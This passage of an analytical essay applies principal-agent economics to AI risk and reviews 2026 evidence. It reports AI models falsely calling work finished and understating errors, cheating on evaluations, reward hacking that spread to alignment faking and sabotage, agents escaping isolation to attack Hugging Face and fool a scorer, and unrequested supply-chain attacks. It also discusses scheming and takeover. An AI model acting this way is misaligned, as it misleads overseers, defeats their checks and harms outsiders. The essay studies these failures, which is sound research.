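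The principal in these models is usually as rational as the agent. A reader of *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* noted that a rational principal always does at least as well by delegating as by keeping control, since she would otherwise refuse to delegate. This holds on average, though she may be unlucky in a particular case. So the result that principals are no worse off on average for hiring someone follows partly from the models' assumptions. We can use these models to work out how much of the possible gain a principal misses, but not whether she might unknowingly agree to something disastrous.

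In the comments on Hanson's post, Christiano said he thought most economists would treat a smarter agent as a better-informed one, and better information is a standard source of agency loss. Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause trouble, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of that kind of information.

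There does seem to be a reason for concern when the agent is smarter than its supervisor. Suppose an AI system writes a program that its supervisor can't follow. She can't tell whether it solved the problem or found a way to pass her tests, which is the kind of information about effort that Hanson calls problematic. A second system might be able to tell her. But Hanson also lists agents who can easily coordinate as a problem, and coordination may be easier for two copies of the same model than for two employees. So even if intelligence does no harm "all else equal", more capable AI might still make delegation harder, because other things, such as the supervisor's ability to check the work, would change too.

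### Kings and their advisers

Armstrong used historical cases to argue that the modest losses economists find depend on strong institutions. Hanson's young monarch reminded him of Edward V of England, whose "protector" deposed him, probably had him killed, and became Richard III. He also cited Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days, and the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest. He added that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too.

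Hanson replied that a few examples are hardly evidence that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. A reader of Armstrong's post argued that lists of deposed children suffer from selection bias, and that Armstrong needed to show that child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones. If 20% of each group were overthrown, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser would seem to make no difference. Armstrong answered that he had only meant to give an example of an agency problem that economists rarely or never discuss.

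The reader correctly described the evidence needed, but nobody in the exchange offered figures. Even good figures would be hard to interpret. Child rulers have weaker claims on the loyalty of soldiers, and a regent who wants to keep power has to act before the child grows up. If child rulers were betrayed more often than adults, the reason might therefore be their lack of power more than their lack of wisdom. Even if the rates were equal, we could infer little about an adviser far cleverer than any human regent.

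Political economists had already published a model in which more capable agents are more dangerous. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin treat a dictator as the principal and his chief minister, or vizier, as the agent. A competent vizier is better at judging which plotters are worth joining, so he is a greater risk to the ruler. Rulers, especially weak ones, therefore choose mediocre but loyal subordinates.

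Suppose a plot against the ruler needs the vizier's help to succeed, and half of all plots would succeed with it. Joining a winning plot gains him 10, while joining a losing one costs him 30. A vizier who can't tell which plots would win would lose 10 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell joins every plot that would win, so half of all plots succeed. The two viziers are equally greedy and differ only in how well they judge a plot's chances.

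Raising the penalty for a failed plot from 30 to 300 would not deter the able vizier, because he joins only plots that succeed, and after a successful plot nobody is left to punish him. Egorov and Sonin point out more generally that a dictator's punishments depend on his own survival. An employer doesn't have this problem, because the courts can still punish an employee however badly he treats her.

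*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* reaches a similar result in a different way, by allowing that an unemployed subordinate may be rehired after the dictator falls. In this model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, and dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent ones and have shorter tenures.

These results are theoretical and don't show that clever ministers have betrayed their rulers more often. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 Moscow Times article by a co-author of the viziers paper, calls the paper's model a toy model, which can give a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts. But Hanson's claim was also about what economists' models show, and this model shows the opposite. Scott Gehlbach, a political scientist developing a related model, calls it a "peculiar feature"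 that the agent can try to become the principal. In most agency models, the worst an agent can do is a bad job, which helps to explain why Hanson hadn't come across the result in mainstream work.

The rulers in these models limit the danger by hiring less capable ministers. Hanson could fairly say that a child with a wider choice of advisers is no worse off, since she can always pick a less capable one. Christiano answered, in the comments on Hanson's post, that the child is worse off when a neighboring king gets much smarter advisers, because she then has to rely more on her own advisers to keep up.

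Suppose each of two kingdoms is worth 10 to its ruler when both have dull advisers. If only one ruler hires a brilliant adviser, that kingdom is worth 12 and its neighbour 2. If both do, neither has an advantage, but each ruler now risks a coup, so each kingdom is worth 6. Each ruler does better by hiring a brilliant adviser whatever the neighbour does, so both end up with 6 instead of 10. Hanson asked Christiano for a concrete model of how two competitors could both lose from a better pool of agents, and this is about the simplest one possible. The loss in this model comes entirely from the added risk of a coup, so competition would harm neither ruler if brilliant advisers were no riskier than dull ones.

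### Whether the losses are rents

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson took up the dispute in 2020, after consulting Christiano, Hanson and several economists. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, they argue that Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. Christiano told them that people would probably be richer in absolute terms unless they came into conflict with AI. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off as long as the two countries don't fight. He worried that AI systems would collect ordinary rents, accumulate influence, and later compete with people or fight them.

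For example, suppose people's wealth grows from 100 to 300 while AI systems go from owning nothing to owning 2,700. People are then three times as rich but own only a tenth of all wealth. Their smaller share matters little if they want more food or better medicine, but a great deal if they have to bid against AI for something in fixed supply or defend what they own against a party with nine times their resources.

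In the comments on his own post, Hanson had told Christiano that Christiano's essay was clearly about agency failures and not just relative wealth. He had a point, because the police force that suppresses complaints is failing at its job, whether or not it later turns on anybody. Carlier and Davidson admit that Hanson's reading was reasonable given what Christiano had written. Their reply also concentrates on rents, but Hanson was talking about losses too, and small rents would not show that the losses are small.

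Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, offered some historical evidence against the first part of Christiano's story. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has generally improved. This is a good reason to doubt that drifting proxies must eventually make people worse off. But people could usually correct the proxies in the past, so the evidence is less reassuring about a future in which they no longer understand the systems well enough to do so.

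AI agents might not collect any rents. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents would inevitably get some. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, questioned this in the comments on their essay. He pointed to a standard model in which the agent's interests differ from the principal's and she can't fully monitor him, yet he earns no rent because she makes him a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He also expected competition between agents to drive rents to zero. Carlier and Davidson changed their wording to say that AI agents *could* get some rents, and credited him with the correction.

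They also replied that a principal who could monitor perfectly could punish all shirking and so leave no rent. This is true, but it shows only that rents require imperfect monitoring. Dai had asked whether imperfect monitoring is enough to produce rents. It isn't, because an up-front fee paid by the agent, as in the earlier example, can remove the rent even when monitoring is imperfect.

There are reasons to expect AI rents to be small. Developers can copy a system far more easily than an employer can train a second expert, so Carlier and Davidson think competition might be stronger between AI agents than between people. Hanson and Christiano also agree that a system's owner can keep what it earns. Hanson compares AI systems to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence mostly went to their owners, and Christiano says that being superhuman would not by itself make computers rich.

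Other research suggests that rents could grow. Biais and Landier (2020), in *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents*, find that more complex tasks produce larger rents, which gives agents a reason to acquire complex skills. Competition from older agents only partly limits this, because younger agents have longer careers ahead and are easier to motivate. In their model, complexity and rents gradually rise beyond what is best for the principal. The result applies only in part to AI systems, which may well take on more complex work but don't choose skills in order to be paid more.

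Christiano's scenario could still happen without rents, because an agent can gain influence without earning more income, as a general on a modest salary still commands an army. *What failure looks like* includes the possibility that military leaders one day give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The forces would have gained that power by being put in charge of weapons, so measuring their earnings would have given no warning.

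### Actions the principal hasn't thought of

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than anyone and pursues a badly specified goal. In this scenario, the loss does occur while the agent is doing its assigned task. The principal assigned the task because she didn't know it could be carried out in a catastrophic way.

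The vast majority of principal-agent models rule this out, because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A few economists have written unawareness models, which drop that assumption. In one, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve his short-term results at the expense of her future profits, and she loses out when he does.

An example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell shows why economists have found such models uninteresting. A principal asks an AI agent to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The agent invents a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. Suppose the principal pays 20 for the result, the method she has in mind would cost the agent 15, and the catalyst would cost it 1. The agent uses the catalyst because it gains 19 instead of 5. How bad this is for the principal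 depends entirely on how much harm the modeller assumes the catalyst does.

Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, thought economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly. He warned against concluding from the literature that incentives with perverse outcomes "cannot happen". We can't use the model to settle the difficult question of whether the designers of a real system would miss something like the catalyst. Carlier and Davidson mention that the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks simple terms in the objective can easily prevent harmful actions, but we couldn't use an agency model to check whether his terms covered every harmful action.

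Hanson objected in the comments that real employers are unaware of things all the time. If models without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, he argued, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He also argued that a model can be useful even if its conclusion follows directly from its assumptions, as is the case with supply and demand. Either AI involves unawareness of a very different type or scale, he said, or somebody should be able to model it usefully. One of the pair replied that the accident scenario does involve unawareness on a very different scale. He conceded that this counts against the scenario, judging by past experience, but said the difference would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

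That reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how large the gap is and how suddenly it appears. If AI improves gradually, designers will see milder versions of the catalyst first and learn to look for them.

There is even less research on principals who are less rational than their agents. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, asked several contract theorists, and found only two papers. Economists usually study the reverse case, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson had said in the comments on his own post that some models of less rational principals exist and don't show huge added rents. When a reader asked which ones, he replied with search results and links to three papers. The reader reported that none had a principal of limited rationality and a perfectly rational agent.

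Two papers are too few to support a general conclusion either way. Carlier and Davidson add that the results of an agency model depend heavily on the details of the model, and quote the textbook *Contract Theory*: "very few general results can be obtained about the form of optimal contracts". They therefore doubt that there is a general answer to how large AI's rents would be.

Hanson found this unpersuasive. He said that thousands of critiques dismiss economic theory because its assumptions are often wrong and its conclusions depend on them, and that the same could be said against any theory in any field. He is right that a model isn't discredited just because its conclusions depend on its assumptions. But some of the criticisms here are more specific. The models assume that the principal knows what the agent might do, is at least as rational as the agent, and can punish it. These are the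 assumptions that people who worry about AI expect to fail.

### Whether anyone can enforce the contract

*Contract Theory* assumes that courts perfectly enforce any lawful contract. This assumption matters, because *Agency Revisited* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber 2007) shows that legal remedies for breach of duty can eliminate moral hazard and produce the result the parties would have reached with full information. If courts can do that much, the losses that employees cause may be modest mainly because of the courts, rather than because of anything about the employees.

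Hanson accepted that economists usually don't model norms and laws, but said plenty of work on agency doesn't assume enforceable contracts. Some of it concerns contracts that enforce themselves because both sides want to keep doing business. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such contracts would help with very powerful AI. A system that the police and the army couldn't restrain would have little to gain from people's continued cooperation, since it could copy itself or work with other AI systems instead.

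They do expect contracts to be enforceable when AI systems are about as smart as people, or when powerful AI helps to enforce them. They also argue, crediting Garfinkel, that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would promptly notice and stop using the systems. A reader of their essay replied that this assumes people get a chance to learn by trial and error, and that a sudden jump in capability or a deceptive system could prevent this. People might also notice the problem but keep using the systems because the benefits still outweighed the losses they had seen so far.

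People could also become unable to stop using AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, the system as a whole would be much more powerful than humans and could clearly prevent them from reversing the decision. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on timing. The freedom to stop using AI is a restraint while people can manage without it, but it weakens as they delegate more tasks that they would struggle to take back.

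Another reader thought it was a mistake to ask about enforcement at all. Nobody will sue an AI system for breach of contract, the reader argued, because the "contract" is the system's own motivation, which it can be relied on to follow. Carlier and Davidson agreed that enforcement would not be an issue by default, but they kept the ideas of a contract and a motivation separate. A developer who gave a system exactly the motives she intended would not need a court. But courts and dismissal matter because people's motives are often not what their employers hoped, and the same would be true of AI systems if training leaves a motivation gap.

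### Employees, regents and bodyguards

Carlier and Davidson wrote that Hanson believes the agency literature is strong evidence against very high rents. Hanson replied that he had made only the point about the burden of argument. This more modest claim is fair, because anyone who predicts disaster from an agency problem should explain why ordinary agency problems so rarely end in one.

Hanson's critics have given him part of an explanation. An agent can do catastrophic harm if it has options its principal doesn't know about, or if it can escape punishment by overthrowing whoever would punish it. The theorem on outcome-based objectives partly provides the kind of concrete model he asked for, although it assumes that no safeguard holds. His critics have not shown that AI systems will have such options or be able to escape punishment this way. So Hanson can reasonably ask for evidence about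 particular systems, but he can't use the number of papers on agency to argue that no such evidence will be found.

The absence of a result is evidence against it only if somebody would probably have found it if it were true. Economists have had good reason to look for large losses in firms, so the fact that they haven't found many is some evidence that such losses are uncommon there. They have had little reason to study an agent much cleverer than its principal, because they had no examples. Takuro Yamashita, another economist consulted by Carlier and Davidson, said that economists had mostly not modelled limits on the principal's rationality because of the questions they had been asking. The gap in the literature is therefore not evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous.

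Rauba and colleagues argue that economists have studied more of this problem than AI researchers realise. They say that terms for AI scheming, such as "deferred subversion", already have definitions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested agents. If so, economic theory can help to describe an agent that waits for a chance to subvert its principal, but we can't use it to predict how often training will produce one.

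The best human comparison for an AI system depends on what the system controls. Employees are a good comparison for a system that books travel or answers customers and that its owner can switch off. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies both the economics and the common law of agency to AI agents, which makes sense as long as the people responsible for those agents remain answerable to a court. Regents are a better comparison for a system that runs the institutions that would otherwise restrain it. Carlier and Davidson suggest bodyguards, after Hanson advised them to look for strange past situations that resemble the ones people fear. A bodyguard has little authority, but to protect a ruler he must be armed and close enough to kill the ruler.

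The comparison also has to match the number of agents. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, while Christiano was worried about at least one of them. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a one in a thousand chance of betraying its principal disastrously, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent. But copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently. If either all of them failed or none did, the chance of any failure would be only one in a thousand, but a failure would leave no loyal systems to help stop the rest.

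Greater capability therefore doesn't always make an agent worse for its principal. An able employee is usually better for an employer than a less able one, and the same should be true of an AI system whose owner understands what it might do and can stop it. Premise 3 is strongest when capability gives the agent options nobody has foreseen, or lets it remove the people who would hold it to account. The second possibility makes premise 3 harder to separate from premise 4, because a sufficiently capable agent can weaken its restraints even if people have built them.

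## How current AI systems depart from what they are asked to do

The case for premises 2 and 3 has so far rested on theory, small experiments and comparisons with people. By 2026 developers were giving AI systems jobs that would take a person hours or days, and outside testers were recording how the systems carried them out. These records provide evidence on whether gaps appear when nobody is trying to produce them, whether they do harm, and whether they grow as systems become more capable. The evidence differs a good deal between these three questions, though people often treat a yes to one as a yes to all.

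### Work that only looks finished

In 2023 Phelps and Ranson ran one of the first tests of language models in a principal-agent conflict. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, as agents in a simple online shopping task, and found that both overrode their principal's objectives. The researchers had set up the conflict themselves, so their experiment shows only that models can do this.

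People who use AI for real work provide better evidence about ordinary use. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an account of several months spent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for long software and research projects. The models often stopped before the work was done, reported it as finished, and understated what had gone wrong.

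In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added none of the interruption points and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they checked hadn't changed. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the restructuring, it answered that it hadn't.

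Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model told him the job was done. He also had several copies of a model look for ways to improve a score, and asked another copy to combine their methods and explain the differences. One method was blatant cheating. The copy that combined them didn't point this out until it was asked, when it did so immediately. By then he had wasted time refining the result.

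These quick admissions suggest that the models had the relevant information all along. Greenblatt is less sure that they were aware of it while they worked. A direct question also makes an error easier for a model to find. He attributes some of the failures to a mixture of poor motivation and poor ability.

He attributes this to training that rewards the wrong thing when work is hard to check. If a grader can't tell good research from research that merely looks good, both earn the same reward, and the second usually takes less effort. He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it consists of many separate habits that happened to score well, and doesn't think the models are sabotaging anything.

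This makes the two gaps harder to separate. Training had a specification gap, because the grader's score left out things a careful reader would have noticed. The user then faces a motivation gap, because his instructions were clear but the model pursued something else. Greenblatt found that the AI models were most likely to skip parts of a job that were difficult and whose absence wouldn't show, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts.

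Instructions helped only partly. He gave the model a checklist to complete before stopping and required it to declare that it had done so, but the declaration was sometimes false. When a second model reviewed the work and found something missing, the first would claim it had run short of time, although there was no deadline. With enough of these measures he mostly contained the problem, but the work became slower and more bloated.

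Greenblatt cautions that these results may not generalise, because his tasks were unusually hard, difficult to check, and often left to agents that ran for a long time without supervision. He expects far less trouble when a programmer works closely with a model on routine code. In his experience, Opus 4.6 cheated more than Opus 4.5, but he had also switched to tasks that make cheating more likely. He saw cheating well over half the time on some of these tasks. He also gave about a 70 percent chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks similarly close to the models' limits.

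Other users have reported similar behaviour. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one reader quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make his plots match instead of looking for the errors. An employee of an AI company accepted Greenblatt's specific claims but objected that he had left out the good news. The employee argued that current models don't scheme against their developers and will generally admit to mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this.

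Another reader compared the behaviour to that of people in large organisations, who win promotion partly by seeming more competent than they are. The comparison is fair, and it makes the behaviour sound less alarming. It also supports premise 2, because the cause in both cases is an evaluator who can judge only appearances, and the AI does not need an employee's ambition to behave this way.

### Cheating under test

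We can't easily estimate from one researcher's experience how often AI systems depart from what they are asked to do. Organisations that test models can count these departures, but the tasks they use are artificial.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR scored cheating. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

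| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The middle row is so uncertain because excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It adds that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect this rate.

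So developers and their customers can't assume a high score reflects the ability they wanted to measure. A manager who pays by results has the same problem with an employee, but she can usually check whether the customer received the goods. METR, by contrast, couldn't estimate to within a factor of twenty how long a task Sol could handle.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar count on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each had to find hidden strings of text inside simulated computer networks, under clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs in which a model broke the rules or took a shortcut ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Nobody had asked for this, and all five models did it, so gaps between instructions and behavior seem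 to appear without anyone seeking them. But in roughly nine runs out of ten, the testers found no cheating.

Cheating in training may also lead to other misbehaviour. In an experiment reported in 2025, Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' goals and trying to sabotage code meant for safety research. Describing the cheating differently during training largely prevented this other misbehaviour. The experiment shows that a fault in the reward for one task can affect behaviour on very different tasks, but it can't show how often a model would discover such cheats unaided, because the researchers supplied them.

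### An attack on an outside company

Most of the harm in Greenblatt's account is lost time and misplaced confidence. An incident in July 2026 was much more serious. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' recorded reasoning shows they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

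METR concluded that the agents broke into another company's systems mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. A fault in the benchmark had given many of them impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't built such a check.

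The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a pass mark, which was a proxy for skill. Their motive involved no hostility towards the company and no long-term plan. The attack partly supports the idea behind instrumental convergence, that a narrow aim can make information and allies worth acquiring. But some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to help the others, which doesn't fit a simple picture in which each agent protects itself and its own score.

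The incident also suggests that knowing the rules is not enough to make agents follow them, since hundreds of these agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope.

Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, writes that the agents tried to manipulate the records of what they had done but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is a little reassuring about their aims but less so about the consequences, because a record altered to mislead a scorer will also mislead any person who relies on it.

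The figure of 700 doesn't measure how often AI agents attack outsiders, because OpenAI had told the models to break into things and only a small minority of the agents it launched joined the exchange. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent. But the departures weren't independent. One agent opened the main channel, more than 50 had joined within a few hours, and they then divided up the work. Multiplying small separate chances of misbehaviour would not have accounted for this coordination.

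The harm to Hugging Face also falls outside agency loss, because the company had delegated nothing to these agents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". The word "warning" seems right, because what the incident revealed about the agents was grave, while the known damage was much less serious.

Developers' own assessments of risk are less alarming. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as very low. It also reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as low, a step up from very low.

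These ratings are compatible with the July incident, because they come from another company and concern other models, and because a model can have a low chance of causing serious harm and still misbehave often in minor ways. But Anthropic's risk rating has risen. *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier system card, quotes the company's view that the risk was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic had also called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin. Both statements can be true if the model misbehaves less often but could do more damage when it does. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, writing that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster.

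### Consistent errors and random ones

Loss of control requires a system that pursues a wrong goal steadily, so it matters whether models' errors are consistent or random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of error models make. They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, but it is right on average, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

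Hägele and colleagues gave each question to a model at least 30 times. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about how the model would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. In every case, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts with more reasoning were still more erratic.

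The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

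Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, misalignment would be less likely to lead to loss of control. But their measure, incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance (random error) rather than bias (consistent error), so it can rise even when both fall. For example, a small model might have an error of 40, half from bias and half from variance, and a large model an error of 10, with 2 from bias and 8 from variance. Incoherence would be 50 percent for the small model and 80 percent for the large one, even though the large model makes fewer errors of both kinds.

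The choice of tasks matters more. Exam questions and programming tests have right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals for such tasks contained no serious mistakes. They worry that where the training goal is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore apply to systems with roughly the right goal. Greenblatt's models and the agents in the July incident seem instead to have learned from, or aimed at, a flawed measure of success.

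An agent can also pursue a consistent goal by erratic means. The agents in July tried many methods over several days. Most of those methods served the same end, but anyone who compared only the agents' actions might have judged them incoherent. Hägele and colleagues took a step towards studying open-ended behaviour by comparing the meanings of written answers to safety questions, but they acknowledge that bias is not well defined for such answers. They also studied models that newer ones had surpassed by the autumn of 2026.

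Random error is easier to correct than bias. If a model answers the same question 16 times and someone averages the results, the variance falls to a sixteenth, while the bias stays the same. Hägele and colleagues point out that this rarely works for actions in the world, because nobody can undo a deleted file or a sent payment to average it with other attempts.

### How often and how much

Early research gave mixed answers on whether more capable systems misbehave more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues gave agents of varying ability a flawed reward. In a traffic simulation, for example, they rewarded a high average speed when the real aim was short journeys. More capable agents learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that those on the motorway could keep moving. Across several such settings, more capable agents often earned a higher reward but did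 worse on the true goal, and in some cases the change came suddenly as capability increased.

The other study, on over-optimising learned rewards, by Gao and colleagues (2022), measured the decline more exactly. They treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then chose the best of many answers according to a smaller model. If d measures how far this selection moves the answers from the original model's, the true score followed

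true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true score climbs to 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero when d is 10, while the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger reward models put off the decline. But a larger language model, trained against the same reward, didn't over-optimise it any more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so this is modest evidence, but it goes against the idea that a more capable agent must exploit a given reward more.

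The cheating rates AISI measured don't rise steadily as models get newer or more capable. OpenAI's three models, from oldest to newest, cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent of runs. The Decoder reports that the first figure comes from 475 runs, which makes it uncertain by about three percentage points either way. If the other two come from similar numbers of runs, the differences among the three could easily be chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of runs, more often than the more capable Mythos Preview.

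Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, shows why a rate of misbehaviour isn't enough. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic workplace settings. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said that on one measure Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

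Socket, a security company, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out contrary independent results. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports AISI's figures. In a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity switched off, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 percent. In these supply-chain attacks, the model tampered with software that its real target relied on. AISI's explanation, as summarised by SecurityBrief UK, is that the agent was persistently pursuing its assigned objective.

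Astra's rate of completed attacks was nearly five times Sol's, but this doesn't show that Astra was more willing to attack, because the rate also depends on skill. If both models had tried in 40 percent of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 16 percent of its attempts and Astra in 73 percent, the results would be almost exactly the ones AISI found. Astra could even have been less willing than Sol.

Astra is more skilled at attacks than Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, gives success rates for attacks on real, current software. Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 30 percent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 percent for Sol. If unauthorised attacks succeeded at the same rates, Astra would have to attempt 78 percent fewer easy attacks than Sol, and 50 percent fewer medium ones, to keep the number of successes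 at each level from rising.

Real attempts won't match the test's mixture of targets, so that calculation is only an illustration. But it supports a modest version of premise 3, that as models become more capable, each departure from the task can do more damage, even if departures don't become more common. A new model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor may still be more dangerous if its ability to do harm has grown enough.

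### Inferring future risk from present cases

The philosopher Leonard Dung had drawn a stronger conclusion from much weaker systems in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), which began with two cases. The first was ChatGPT, which confidently stated falsehoods and which users could talk into making offensive remarks despite OpenAI's training. The second was an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in one spot, crashing repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race.

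A weak chess program that loses isn't misaligned, because its goal is still to win. Dung gives three reasons to think that lack of ability doesn't explain his cases. Entering a race is no harder than finding the loop that earns the most points, so the agent could have raced. A less capable agent might have missed the loop and raced properly. And ChatGPT often did better when the user just reworded the request, so it must already have had the ability. The last reason applies equally to Greenblatt's models, which could find the flaws in their own work when he asked.

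He infers that misalignment is hard to predict, sometimes hard to detect, and hard to remedy. It arises under different training methods, it makes systems less useful, and machine learning produces some degree of it by default. He then argues that most of these problems get worse as systems become more capable. People will find it harder to judge the work of a system that reasons better than they do, and such a system will be better at exploiting flaws in its reward. If it can also resist correction, its developers can no longer learn by trial and error. A system that understands its own situation might behave well only until it no longer needs to.

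Dung also gives two reasons for expecting less risk. Developers have little incentive to release a system that doesn't do what people want, and a more capable system may generalise better from the feedback it receives. Later evidence gives some support for both the concern and the optimism. The July agents looked for flaws in their test far more ingeniously than the boat-racing agent could have. To the extent that OpenAI's reports are accurate, the improvements from Sol to Astra are what his reasons for optimism would lead us to expect.

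Dung's argument depends on present cases being representative, but he chose two in which something had gone wrong, and he accepts that others might have different features. Such cases can prove that misalignment occurs, but we can't use them to estimate how often. The evidence from 2026 has the same limit, because people write essays about projects that a model faked but seldom about ones it finished. Some of that evidence also comes from the same person, since Greenblatt, who wrote the best-known complaint, was one of the three people who investigated the July incident. Dung also uses "default" to mean only that some mismatch will remain without a dedicated effort to remove it, which is much weaker than claiming that serious harm will follow.

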